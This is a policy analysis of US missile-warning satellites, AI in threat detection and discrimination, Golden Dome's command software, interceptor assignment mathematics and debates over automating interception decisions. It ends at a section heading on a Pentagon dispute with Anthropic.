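The dates have slipped repeatedly. Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch from Vandenberg* reports that SDA expected to launch the first Tranche 1 tracking satellites in early 2026. Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, a launch listing and a fairly weak source, now gives the first half of 2027. The relay satellites are further ahead. By July 2026, 63 of the 126 in Tranche 1 were in orbit, but Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reports that SDA had not yet switched on the laser links between them. SDA had just resumed launches after a nine-month pause to fix software and hardware faults, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long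 pause, tech issues* (2026). For the medium-orbit system, *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the contractor Kratos completed a requirements review, an early step in development.

On the ground, the Space Force uses a system called FORGE to combine data from several sensors. SciTec, which develops FORGE, added infrared data from geosynchronous orbit in October 2026, according to *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026), an article on an investor news site. SDA has its own ground network, in which each satellite manufacturer supplies a system for its own satellites and these systems feed a common one built by General Dynamics. General Dynamics representatives told GAO that connecting the systems had been like joining railway tracks that did not line up. SDA launched its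 first Tranche 1 satellites before it had finished testing the ground systems.

### From a bright pixel to a track

Sunlight on cloud can be bright, as a rocket plume is, so conventional detection software estimates the background from earlier images and neighbouring pixels, subtracts it, and flags any pixel that is still brighter than a threshold. Suppose a sensor has a million pixels and the subtraction leaves only random noise that follows a bell curve. A threshold four standard deviations above the average would produce about 32 false detections per image. At five standard deviations there would be about one in every three or four images, and at six about one in every thousand. But a higher threshold also makes the software miss more dim missiles. Engineers can use a lower threshold if they require several detections in a row along a plausible path, because random noise seldom forms such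 a path.

Real backgrounds make detection harder, because the edge of a cloud can stay bright for many images and, from low orbit, the whole scene moves quickly across the sensor. Defence officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the "most uncertain aspect" of SDA's tracking satellites. SDA replied that its contractors had shown several times that their clutter-suppression algorithms worked from low orbit on a range of targets. But these demonstrations were far from operational warning, since an operator prompted the satellite to record for ten minutes and the raw recording took days to reach the ground. Tranche 1 will be SDA's first attempt to detect launches without prompting and report them in near real time.

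Machine learning could well help with detection. Engineers could train a neural network on sequences of images to distinguish a missile's plume from the edge of a cloud by how each brightens and moves. Real training data are comparatively plentiful, because satellites constantly record natural backgrounds and also observe space launches, missile tests and missiles fired in wars, such as those the Defense Support Program observed in Iraq in 1991.

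The software then has to link each detection to the right object. A conventional tracker predicts where each object should appear in the next image, searches a small area around that point and matches the readings there to existing tracks. This is easy when only one missile is in view, but five objects close together can be paired with five new readings in 120 ways, and ten objects with ten readings in about 3.6 million. Established algorithms can find the best match between two images without trying every pairing, but a wrong match may look reasonable for several images. Some trackers therefore keep several possible histories for the same objects until later readings rule some of them out. A learned model could improve the matching by using small differences in brightness or flicker.

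AI could not reliably separate objects that the sensor has merged into one blur. From 36,000 km away, a telescope with a 30 cm mirror, working at an infrared wavelength of three micrometres, cannot resolve objects less than about 440 m apart. From 2,000 km, the limit is about 24 m. These are best cases that ignore pixel size. They help explain why closely spaced objects are a problem for the sensors as well as the software.

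To predict the path, most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, a method published in 1960 that weighs each new measurement against the prediction. Suppose the software predicts that a missile has travelled 100 km, with a typical error of 2 km, and a sensor measures 103 km, with a typical error of 1 km. The filter gives each figure a weight in inverse proportion to the square of its error, so the measurement gets four-fifths of the weight:

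new estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (103 − 100) = 102.4 km

Combining the two figures reduces the typical error to about 0.9 km, which is lower than the error of either alone. For a warhead coasting in space, the next prediction is very accurate because gravity determines its path. For a glider, the filter has to allow for turns, so engineers run several models of its motion at once and give more weight to those that best fit the latest readings. Engineers might use machine learning to predict common turns from past flights, but there are few such flights to train on, and the attacker can program a different route.

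On SDA's satellites, an onboard processor is meant to do the detecting and linking. It produces a two-dimensional track of an object's position in the image, motion and brightness, and sends the track to the ground. A contractor told GAO that the demonstration satellites were launched without the software to do this, and that the first of them received it only in March 2025, after nearly two years in space.

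### Adding distance, then finding the warhead

A single satellite can measure the direction to a missile but not its distance. If a second satellite observes the missile from another angle, software can calculate where the two lines of sight cross and produce a three-dimensional track. The track is less accurate when the lines cross at a narrow angle. A pointing error equivalent to 20 m at the missile's distance gives a position error of roughly 20 m if the lines cross at a right angle, but about 230 m if they cross at five degrees. If several objects are close together, the software may pair one satellite's line to a warhead with the other's line to a decoy and calculate a position where there is no object.

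Radar measures distance well, while infrared telescopes usually measure direction better, so the two complement each other. Before combining their data, the software has to correct for differences in the sensors' clocks and alignment. For a warhead travelling at 7 km a second, a clock error of a hundredth of a second shifts its apparent position by 70 m. Most of this work is geometry, which conventional algorithms do well. Machine learning could add more when evidence comes in different formats, for example by connecting a radar track with a written intelligence report about preparations at a launch site.

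SDA plans to have its common ground system combine tracks from several satellites in near real time. In January 2026 GAO wrote that SDA and its contractors had not yet shown they could produce the timely, accurate tracks needed against gliders, either on the satellites or on the ground. One demonstration satellite had tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight.

Discrimination begins once there are separate tracks to compare. A heavy warhead cools slowly and may spin steadily, while a balloon changes temperature faster and a scrap of insulation tumbles. Conventional software measures features such as temperature, size and motion, and calculates how much more likely a warhead would be than a decoy to produce those readings. A machine-learning model could instead use the whole sequence of readings, including patterns that engineers had not thought to specify.

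AI would need sensors good enough to record the patterns that distinguish warheads from debris and countermeasures. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for sensors that could make this distinction. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* reports that DIU wanted laboratory prototypes within six to eight months of an award and demonstrations in orbit within 12 to 24 months.

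### Where machine learning is in use, on trial or only wanted

The official documents provide little information about machine learning in operational missile warning. GAO describes algorithms for suppressing clutter and software for fusing tracks, but an algorithm can be anything from a fixed threshold to a neural network. Contractors have tried the clutter-suppression algorithms in orbit, but GAO does not specify whether they include machine learning. Griffith describes FORGE as combining data from multiple sensors, which software could do before machine learning was common. Classified systems may use more machine learning.

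There is much clearer evidence that officials want to use AI in this way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a call for research proposals, covers on-board intelligence and predictive threat analysis, but its first phase is limited to early work such as literature reviews and modelling. Marcia Holmes, the Pentagon's deputy director for Golden Dome, told a conference in early 2026 that AI would help to sort large amounts of data and present options to decision-makers. She was describing a plan, and part of it, matching interceptors to missiles, is a separate problem from detecting, tracking and identifying them.

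### The call for a threat "synthesis engine"

The most detailed request is DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which was open to companies until 24 September 2026. DIU wants AI software that combines live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. The software should detect and classify events, attribute them to particular countries or weapons, and predict how threats will behave. It should show the results to operators and send them directly to other machines to drive automated command and control.

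DIU sets a limit of five seconds, and a goal of two, between data arriving and an operator being able to see or search the result. A warhead travelling at 7 km a second covers 35 km in five seconds and 14 km in two. The time from launch to warning is longer, because the limit excludes the time a satellite needs to collect and transmit its data and the time a person needs to read and consider an alert. Meeting the limit may be hardest during an attack. DIU expects normal traffic of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of up to five gigabytes, about 200 times as much. It considers proof that a product can stay under two seconds during such a burst an advantage, but does not require it.

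DIU wants every alert to carry a confidence score, along with the reasoning behind it and the origin of its data. The reasoning and origin could be more useful in a crisis than the score. Operators could check an alert against the raw sensor data, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980, only if the data could be traced back to each sensor's own reading. DIU does not specify that it must be.

The call allows for three levels of human involvement: "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". DIU does not define these terms. The first two presumably have their usual meanings, applied to handling alerts rather than firing interceptors, and an automated workflow would involve nobody at that stage. But if an automated alert goes straight into software that recommends interceptors, an officer could be asked to approve a shot at an object that no person has identified.

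DIU acknowledges that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of threats current. It wants new software to give "high-confidence notifications" about such objects even when the data are degraded. It is odd to ask for this without qualification, because the software should often report low confidence when a sensor has merged a warhead and a decoy into one point of light.

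A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, also notes that Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI company Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, to bring AI into missile defence. Such partnerships indicate where the companies expect the money to go, but they are not evidence that the technology works.

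### Why discrimination is hard to learn

Real training data are much scarcer for discrimination than for detection. The United States can observe other countries' missile tests, but those countries choose what to fly and may keep their best decoys for a war. A model trained on American intercept tests, where the decoys were unusually bright or dim, could score perfectly by judging brightness alone. It could then fail against a decoy that an attacker had made to match the warhead.

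Simulation can supply millions of examples, and DIU looks favourably on companies that can generate or use synthetic data. But simulated decoys cool and tumble according to their programmers' assumptions. If the programmers got the material of a balloon decoy slightly wrong, a model trained on the simulation may rely on a temperature difference that does not exist in reality. Testing the model on more examples from the same simulator would not reveal the mistake. DIU also wants companies to check their models against representative operational cases, which is a better test if such cases exist. Companies will first demonstrate their products in an unclassified environment, which presumably rules out using the most sensitive recordings of foreign missiles.

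An attacker can respond to the defence by altering a warhead's coating, releasing objects in a different order or building a new missile. A classifier that must choose among known types will label an unfamiliar object as one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, but they have to decide how unusual an object must be to be placed in it, without examples of the objects they are trying to catch.

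A model's confidence scores can mislead if the mix of warheads and decoys in its training data differs from the mix in a real attack. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the objects that receive a score of 90 per cent really are warheads. Suppose a model is well calibrated on equal numbers of warheads and decoys, and it gives an object a score of 90 per cent. This means a warhead is nine times as likely as a decoy to produce the sensor readings. But if a real missile releases one warhead and 19 decoys, the odds that a given object is the warhead are 1 to 19 before the measurement. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 19, so the score should be about 32 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know how many decoys to expect, but the attacker decides that number.

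Checking calibration takes many trials. If a model picked the right object in all of 20 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate was below one per cent would take about 300 tests without a mistake, and the main American homeland system has had only 20 intercept tests. Nobody can check the calibration of a score for the chance that a nuclear missile attack is under way, because no such attack has ever happened.

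### What "adaptive" software would change

The word "adaptive" can describe ordinary software. A Kalman filter changes its estimate of a missile's position with every reading, but its rules stay the same, so engineers can test them in advance. Operators might also load a description of a new missile into a program that otherwise stays the same. Retraining a machine-learning model on new data, by contrast, changes how it turns readings into identifications. DIU wants software that continuously updates its models of how weapons perform, and gives credit for automated retraining and deployment.

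Without retraining, a model would become less useful as opponents built new missiles, and DIU complains that existing threat models go out of date. But retraining can also damage abilities the model already had. The same internal numbers in a neural network contribute to many identifications, so adjusting them to recognise a new glider could make the model worse at recognising an older missile, or cause it to classify some space launches as attacks. An opponent might also stage unusual test flights in the hope that the results would end up in the training data.

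A test result therefore applies only to the version that engineers tested. Before a retrained model goes into service, they should recheck its confidence scores and test it on the old missile types as well as the new one, on past causes of false alarms such as sunlit cloud and falling rocket bodies, and at the data rates of a large attack. They could keep the working version fixed while they continue to collect data, run the new version beside it without letting it issue alerts, and switch only after comparing the two. This would be slower than continuous learning, but every command post would use the same version, and engineers could go back to the old one if the new one failed. DIU asks for documents that would let the government evaluate models and their training data, but does not specify which tests a retrained model must pass before it replaces the old one.

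The software also needs retesting when the hardware changes, even if the model stays the same. Sensors differ in noise and sharpness, so software that worked well with one may perform poorly with another. GAO reports that SDA will have to demonstrate each contractor's type of infrared sensor in orbit together with its clutter-suppression algorithm. SDA plans to order a new tranche of satellites every two years.

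## How Golden Dome's software is meant to match interceptors to missiles

Once sensors have tracked objects and estimated which are warheads, a defence has to choose which interceptors to fire at which objects. In American defences today, several programs share this work. One network passes tracks between systems, each weapon's own software calculates its shots, and crews normally approve the shots. With Golden Dome, the Pentagon wants to put one layer of software above all these systems.

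### The command systems already in use

The Missile Defense Agency, which develops most American missile defences, connects them through Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC). According to CSIS's *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)*, the first workstation entered service in 2004, and commanders had more than 70 by 2016. C2BMC receives tracks from satellites, ground radars, ships and missile batteries, and shows commanders in different regions the same picture.

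C2BMC mostly automates data handling. It manages tracks, points some radars at particular objects, and passes target information between systems. It also helps commanders plan a defence and choose between possible shots, but each weapon's fire-control software does the detailed calculations. Shephard's *Lockheed Martin enhances C2BMC system* (2019) describes an upgrade that lets the Navy's Aegis ships engage a missile using only data from distant sensors, so a ship can fire before the target rises above the horizon of the ship's own radar.

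The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) works at the level of individual batteries. It connects operations centres, Patriot launchers, and Patriot and Sentinel radars in one fire-control network, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026) explains that Patriot, THAAD and short-range batteries each used to have their own radar picture, fire-control logic and command post. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 suffered from this lack of a shared picture. IBCS software combines the radars' readings and classifies the objects, and an operations centre can use one battery's radar to guide another battery's interceptor.

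The Army's tests of IBCS have involved few targets. On 2 October 2025, a battalion used it against two manoeuvring cruise missiles in what *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) calls a contested environment. A flight test that August was the first live firing with production hardware, which the Army is now sending to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (EDR Magazine, 2025), a release from the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman. Both results are useful for air defence but provide little evidence about how IBCS would perform against an attack by dozens of ICBMs with decoys.

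C2BMC had a more relevant test in June 2025, when the new discrimination radar in Alaska tracked a target that resembled an ICBM and reported it to C2BMC. The data then went to the fire-control software of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which simulated an interception, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review of fiscal year 2025. The Missile Defense Agency's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* reports that the first indications were positive for all three systems. Nobody launched an interceptor, so the test went only as far as the decision to fire. C2BMC has also relayed information about threats between sensors and weapons during real missile attacks.

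DOT&E is much less satisfied with the evidence on how the connected system would cope with a large attack. Tests have included too few realistic countermeasures, large raids and clouds of debris from earlier interceptions. MDA often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to imitate combat. Simulation is therefore very important, since MDA will not fire 44 interceptors in a test. But MDA stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system in fiscal year 2024 and did not resume the next year. DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without one. MDA also has not rigorously tested the connected system against cyberattack in realistic conditions.

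### The interceptors, and the choice they make themselves

The software currently has one type of interceptor to assign against an ICBM attack on the American homeland. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still counts 44 ground-based interceptors, which the United States built to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. DOT&E says they can defend against a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures.

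They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, but failed three times in a row in the early 2010s, after which Congress demanded a plan for fixing the system. The plan lacked the detail Congress needed to judge it, according to a GAO review reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* reports that in March 2019 MDA fired two interceptors at one ICBM target for the first time, and that the test succeeded. In December 2023 MDA tested an interceptor that can fly with only two of its three rocket stages, which lets it release the kill vehicle earlier and reach closer targets. DOT&E's test lists include no live interception attempt by the system between then and September 2025.

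Eleven hits in 20 tests is a success rate of 55 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the tests had been realistic. If the defenders fire four interceptors at one warhead, and each shot succeeds or fails independently, all four would miss about one time in 25 at a 55 per cent success rate, and about one time in five at 32 per cent.

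MDA is developing a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor. In 2024, MDA planned to begin fielding it in 2028. GAO warned that MDA was testing the design with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use the interceptor.

After launch, the fire-control software sends the kill vehicle updated target data through a network of ground terminals, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The kill vehicle's own software then compares the points of light from its infrared sensor with the data from the ground, makes the final choice of which one it treats as the warhead, and steers towards it.

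The longer the kill vehicle waits to choose its target, the better its view of the objects but the harder it is to change course. To switch to an object 200 m to one side, it needs a sideways speed of 20 m a second if it changes its aim ten seconds before impact, but 100 m a second if it does so two seconds before. No person could review the choice in that time. A person therefore approves firing at what the ground sensors have identified as a probable warhead, and software on the kill vehicle picks the object to hit.

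### What Golden Dome adds

On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence against missile attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones. He called it Iron Dome for America but soon renamed it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

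In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), the missile defence specialist Tom Karako calls Golden Dome an initiative to connect existing defences in better ways and to develop new ones. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, calls the command software Golden Dome's "glue layer". His priorities were to build this layer by the summer of 2026 and connect interceptors to it by the summer of 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*.

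US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, would operate the software. Its commander, General Gregory Guillot, told Congress in March 2026 that a dozen or more separate command systems had to feed one screen, from which operators could follow a missile through every phase and bring in any suitable sensor or weapon. This is harder than sharing tracks, because to recommend a shot the software would need data on where every interceptor is, which targets it can reach, how likely it is to hit them and whether another system has already fired.

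Nine companies are building the layer. Six formed a consortium in 2025, each with its own Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The companies divide the work among themselves and report to Guetlein every week. They can vote to remove a member that falls behind, though Guetlein's chief engineer makes the final decision. The government acts as lead integrator and owns the technical baseline, which is the agreed description of what the companies are building. This account comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, which also reports Guetlein's statement that a live demonstration had shown the new network to be "comparable", so far, to the older MDA and Army systems.

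Matching C2BMC and IBCS within months would be quick progress, if Guetlein's comparison is fair. But he gave no details, and "comparable" could mean anything from displaying the same tracks to recommending equally good shots. Matching the older systems is also a modest standard, because the Pentagon's reason for building the new layer is that they do not do enough.

Larger tests followed, and the first two focused on software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said they covered the greatest distances the military had ever used for such tests. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that he promised "bigger and more complex" ones over the next year. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command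 system had "passed with flying colors". Her office has released almost nothing that outsiders could use to check her claim. The most useful figures would be the number of simultaneous targets, how often the software recommended a bad shot, and how it performed when a sensor or communications link failed.

### Two stages, with modest aims for the first

In September 2026 Guetlein said publicly that the program would first defend against attacks by "rogue" states and "coercive decapitation" attacks, which are surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The Pentagon would do this by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems. The second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers and better sensors. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes this as the first public detail on how the Pentagon would realistically carry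 out Trump's order. The 2028 aim is far more limited than defence against a full Russian or Chinese attack, and more plausible because the software would have fewer missiles to deal with and most of the weapons already exist.

Interceptors in orbit are the largest planned addition. They would hit missiles during the boost phase, before the missiles release warheads and decoys, and some designs would also work in midcourse. Twelve companies hold prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in a competition with four milestones. Guetlein announced in August that all 12 had passed the first, ground tests of components such as propulsion and data links. Flight tests start in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that can put an interceptor at a chosen point in space, and another $40 million to the first.

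Nobody has yet tried to hit a missile under this program. Even if every interceptor works, orbital mechanics makes the system expensive. A satellite in low orbit is within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so most of the constellation is always out of range. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that stopping up to ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 for each missile. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. At CBO's price of $22 million each, the satellites alone would cost about $660 billion.

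Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, call the result expensive but brittle, and argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Supporters reply that only interceptors in orbit can reach missiles early enough. Even if they are right, an attacker who launches more missiles at once from the same area forces the defender to add satellites all the way round the Earth.

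### The cost, and the money for 2027

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly fulfil Trump's order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had not released its design, so CBO's analysts had to assume one. They included four layers of interceptors:

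| Layer in CBO's assumed design | Size |
|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 7,800 satellites |
| Upper ground layer, against ICBMs | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each |
| Lower ground layer, against ICBMs and gliders | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each |
| Regional layer, against ICBMs, gliders and cruise missiles | 35 sites with THAAD, SM-6 and Patriot interceptors |

The orbital layer accounts for $743 billion, or about 60 per cent of the total, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. This design could fully engage an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

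The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO suggests that the Pentagon is planning something smaller, expects other budgets to pay for some of it, or both. Guetlein says outside analysts have made inaccurate assumptions about a largely secret design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it. His first-stage aims suggest a smaller system than the one CBO priced. He has not disclosed the cost of the command software.

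Congress has not settled Golden Dome's funding for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The Pentagon requested $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that a second reconciliation bill was unlikely. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators instead proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding. They also want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law. The government is now operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026) reports that the White House has asked Congress to allow another $5 billion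 for Golden Dome under the resolution.

Officials disagree about how serious this is. Holmes said in November that the stopgap did not worry her, because the program was working under contracts funded with the nearly $25 billion Congress provided in 2025. Guetlein had warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The existing contracts can keep the work going for a while, but the larger software tests planned for the next year depend on new money.

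### Has the Pentagon bought the decision software?

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but argue that its hardest part is missing. They say the government has bought the sensors and is buying the weapons. The contract awards they reviewed cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but not a rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon, a model for rehearsing that rule or a test to prove it.

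Armed forces often fail after they have detected a threat. In December 2023, staff at an American base in Virginia detected drones overhead on 17 consecutive nights, but they could not establish what the drones were for, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, an attack drone reached an American outpost in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three soldiers. Nobody had fired an interceptor. Better radar alone would not have solved either problem.

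The nine companies have contracts, so the criticism goes too far if it means that nobody is paying for command software. The tests have at least exercised links between sensors and weapons. But the software must also choose shots, and the Pentagon has not published the rules it would use or any measure of how well it chooses. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to specify the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces, and to hire an integrator that does not favour any one manufacturer's hardware. They acknowledge that integration companies are waiting for this work, which gives those companies a commercial interest in the proposal. The proposal is still sensible, because a company that makes interceptors should not be the only one able to check whether the software favours its product.

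### The assignment problem

Mathematicians have studied the choice of shots for decades as the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, the software tries to

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i numbers the interceptors and j numbers the incoming objects. Vⱼ is the damage object j would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i would destroy it. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if it assigns interceptor i to object j and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor can go to only one object.

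The term (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the probability that interceptor i misses object j. Raising it to the power of 0 gives 1, so interceptors assigned elsewhere drop out of the calculation. Πᵢ multiplies these terms for all the interceptors, which gives the probability that object j survives every shot aimed at it. Multiplying this by Vⱼ gives the expected damage from that object, and Σⱼ adds up the expected damage from all objects.

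Suppose the defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success against either of two objects. The first object has a value of 10 and the second a value of 4.

| Shots at first object | Shots at second object | Expected loss if both are warheads | Expected loss if the second has an 80% chance of being a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 4.00 = 4.27 | 0.27 + 0.80 = 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 + 1.20 = 2.10 | 0.90 + 0.24 = 1.14 |
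| 1 | 2 | 3.00 + 0.36 = 3.36 | 3.00 + 0.07 = 3.07 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 + 0.11 = 10.11 | 10.00 + 0.02 = 10.02 |

If both are certainly warheads, the best plan is to fire two interceptors at the more valuable object and one at the other, because each further shot at the same object prevents less expected loss. The first shot at the more valuable object prevents an expected loss of 7, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63. A first shot at the other object prevents 2.8, so the third interceptor is better used there.

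An 80 per cent chance that the second object is a decoy reduces its value from 4 to 0.8. One shot at it would prevent a loss of 0.56, less than the 0.63 from a third shot at the first object, so the best plan is to fire all three at the first. The plan changes when the probability that the second object is a warhead falls below 22.5 per cent, so a small error in a discrimination score near that point can send an interceptor to the wrong object. If the software gave the second object a 20 per cent chance of being a warhead when the true chance was 50 per cent, it would fire all three shots at the first object, for an expected loss of 2.27. Firing two at the first and one at the second would have reduced the expected loss to 1.5.

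When all the interceptors are equally good, a computer can find the best plan by repeatedly adding whichever shot prevents the most loss. This method can fail when the interceptors differ. Suppose two objects each have a value of 10. Interceptor A has a 0.8 chance of stopping the first and a 0.7 chance of stopping the second, while interceptor B has a 0.7 chance of stopping the first and a 0.1 chance of stopping the second. The method starts by assigning A to the first object, because that shot prevents the most loss. B can then do little good, and the expected loss is 10.6. Sending A to the second object and B to the first cuts it to 6. With hundreds of different interceptors and objects, no known method can guarantee the best plan quickly in every case, although existing algorithms often find very good ones.

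Machine learning could help find good plans faster, or estimate the probabilities used in the formula. Guetlein has named AI among the technologies that could reduce the cost of each interception. But a faster solution is of little use if the formula's inputs are wrong, and nobody knows several of them well.

### Values, shared errors and reserves

People have to choose the values before an attack. Karbler, a retired general who led the Army's missile defence command, told the CSIS panel that air defenders rank sites by how important and vulnerable they are, how quickly they could recover and how likely an enemy is to attack them. He added that politics would also affect the ranking. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, expected disputes in Congress over which places Golden Dome would protect. The system's first-stage aim is to stop a decapitation attack, which already implies a high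 value for Washington. Gliders make the values harder to use, because the software may not be able to predict a glider's target until late in its flight.

The success probabilities are uncertain, and the basic formula also treats every shot as independent. But interceptors of the same type may share a fault or all follow the same mistaken identification. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a decoy fools every kill vehicle, and that otherwise each has an 87.5 per cent chance of success. A single shot still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, as in the example above. But two shots would both miss 21 per cent of the time rather than 9 per cent, and three would all miss 20 per cent of the time rather than 3 per cent. Firing more of the same interceptor would achieve almost nothing further, while a different type with a different sensor might help a great deal.

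A defender also has to plan for missiles that may come later. In the example with two certain warheads, the least useful of the three shots prevents an expected loss of 2.1. If the commander keeps that interceptor and another warhead with a value of 10 appears, the interceptor would prevent an expected loss of 7. Keeping it is the better choice if the chance of such a second attack is above 30 per cent. No sensor can measure that chance, so the software's recommendations would depend partly on an intelligence estimate of the enemy's intentions. Leaders may want to know that before they let the software fire by itself.

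### Firing, looking and firing again

In the example with three interceptors and two certain warheads, the defence could instead fire one interceptor at each warhead and keep the third until it sees the results. There is a 49 per cent chance that both shots succeed, leaving the defence with no losses and a spare interceptor. Otherwise, the third interceptor goes to the surviving warhead, or to the more valuable one if both survive. The expected loss falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. If there were time to fire the three interceptors one at a time and check the result of each shot, it would fall to about 1.1.

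These figures assume that the sensors always report correctly whether a shot has hit, but hits are hard to confirm. A collision produces a cloud of debris, and a sensor may mistake a fragment for a surviving warhead or lose the real one among the pieces. DOT&E reports that MDA still lacks validated models of this debris. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2024 lists a network of space sensors for confirming hits, but the equivalent list for 2025 omits it.

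Time also limits this method. An early first shot in midcourse may leave several minutes for a second, but the boost phase is usually too short to check the result and fire again. Ground-based interceptors could still fire at whatever the orbital ones had missed, if Golden Dome's command software passed on each result quickly enough. If the report of a hit arrived late, the ground-based crews would have to either risk wasting interceptors on a warhead that had already been destroyed or hold fire and risk letting one through.

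## Who authorises an interception, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, expects human control over its weapons to vary with the threat. He told a conference on 14 September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, so a person would approve every shot. If the threat accelerates, he would shift the system towards "more and more automation".

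Gopalaswamy and Dant agree that no chain of command could deal with thousands of tracks in the time a large attack allows. They object that Guetlein has described a slider "without deciding who moves it". Somebody has to judge that the threat has accelerated. Somebody also has to decide which shots the software may then take by itself, which it must refuse, and what it should do about a track that could be either a launch or debris. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. If 20 launches within a minute would put the system into automatic mode, for example, an attacker could first fire 20 cheap rockets to make the software waste interceptors.

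Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write and rehearse the rules in advance, as governments have done for nuclear command. American missile warning already has a small rule of this kind, which lets a site commander in a crisis drop the second step for releasing a regional warning. Everyone knows who can make the change and what it does. The Pentagon has published nothing equivalent for Golden Dome.

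Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks. A radar detection can set off a warning within seconds without anyone approving it, because the Israelis wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good argument for advance rules but a weaker one for automatic fire, because a mistaken interception may destroy an aircraft or a rocket, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Golden Dome's crews will also have to rehearse mostly against simulated attacks. Their rules should at least specify which officer can increase automation, what evidence that officer needs, and when control returns to people.

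### The argument over a hypothetical attack

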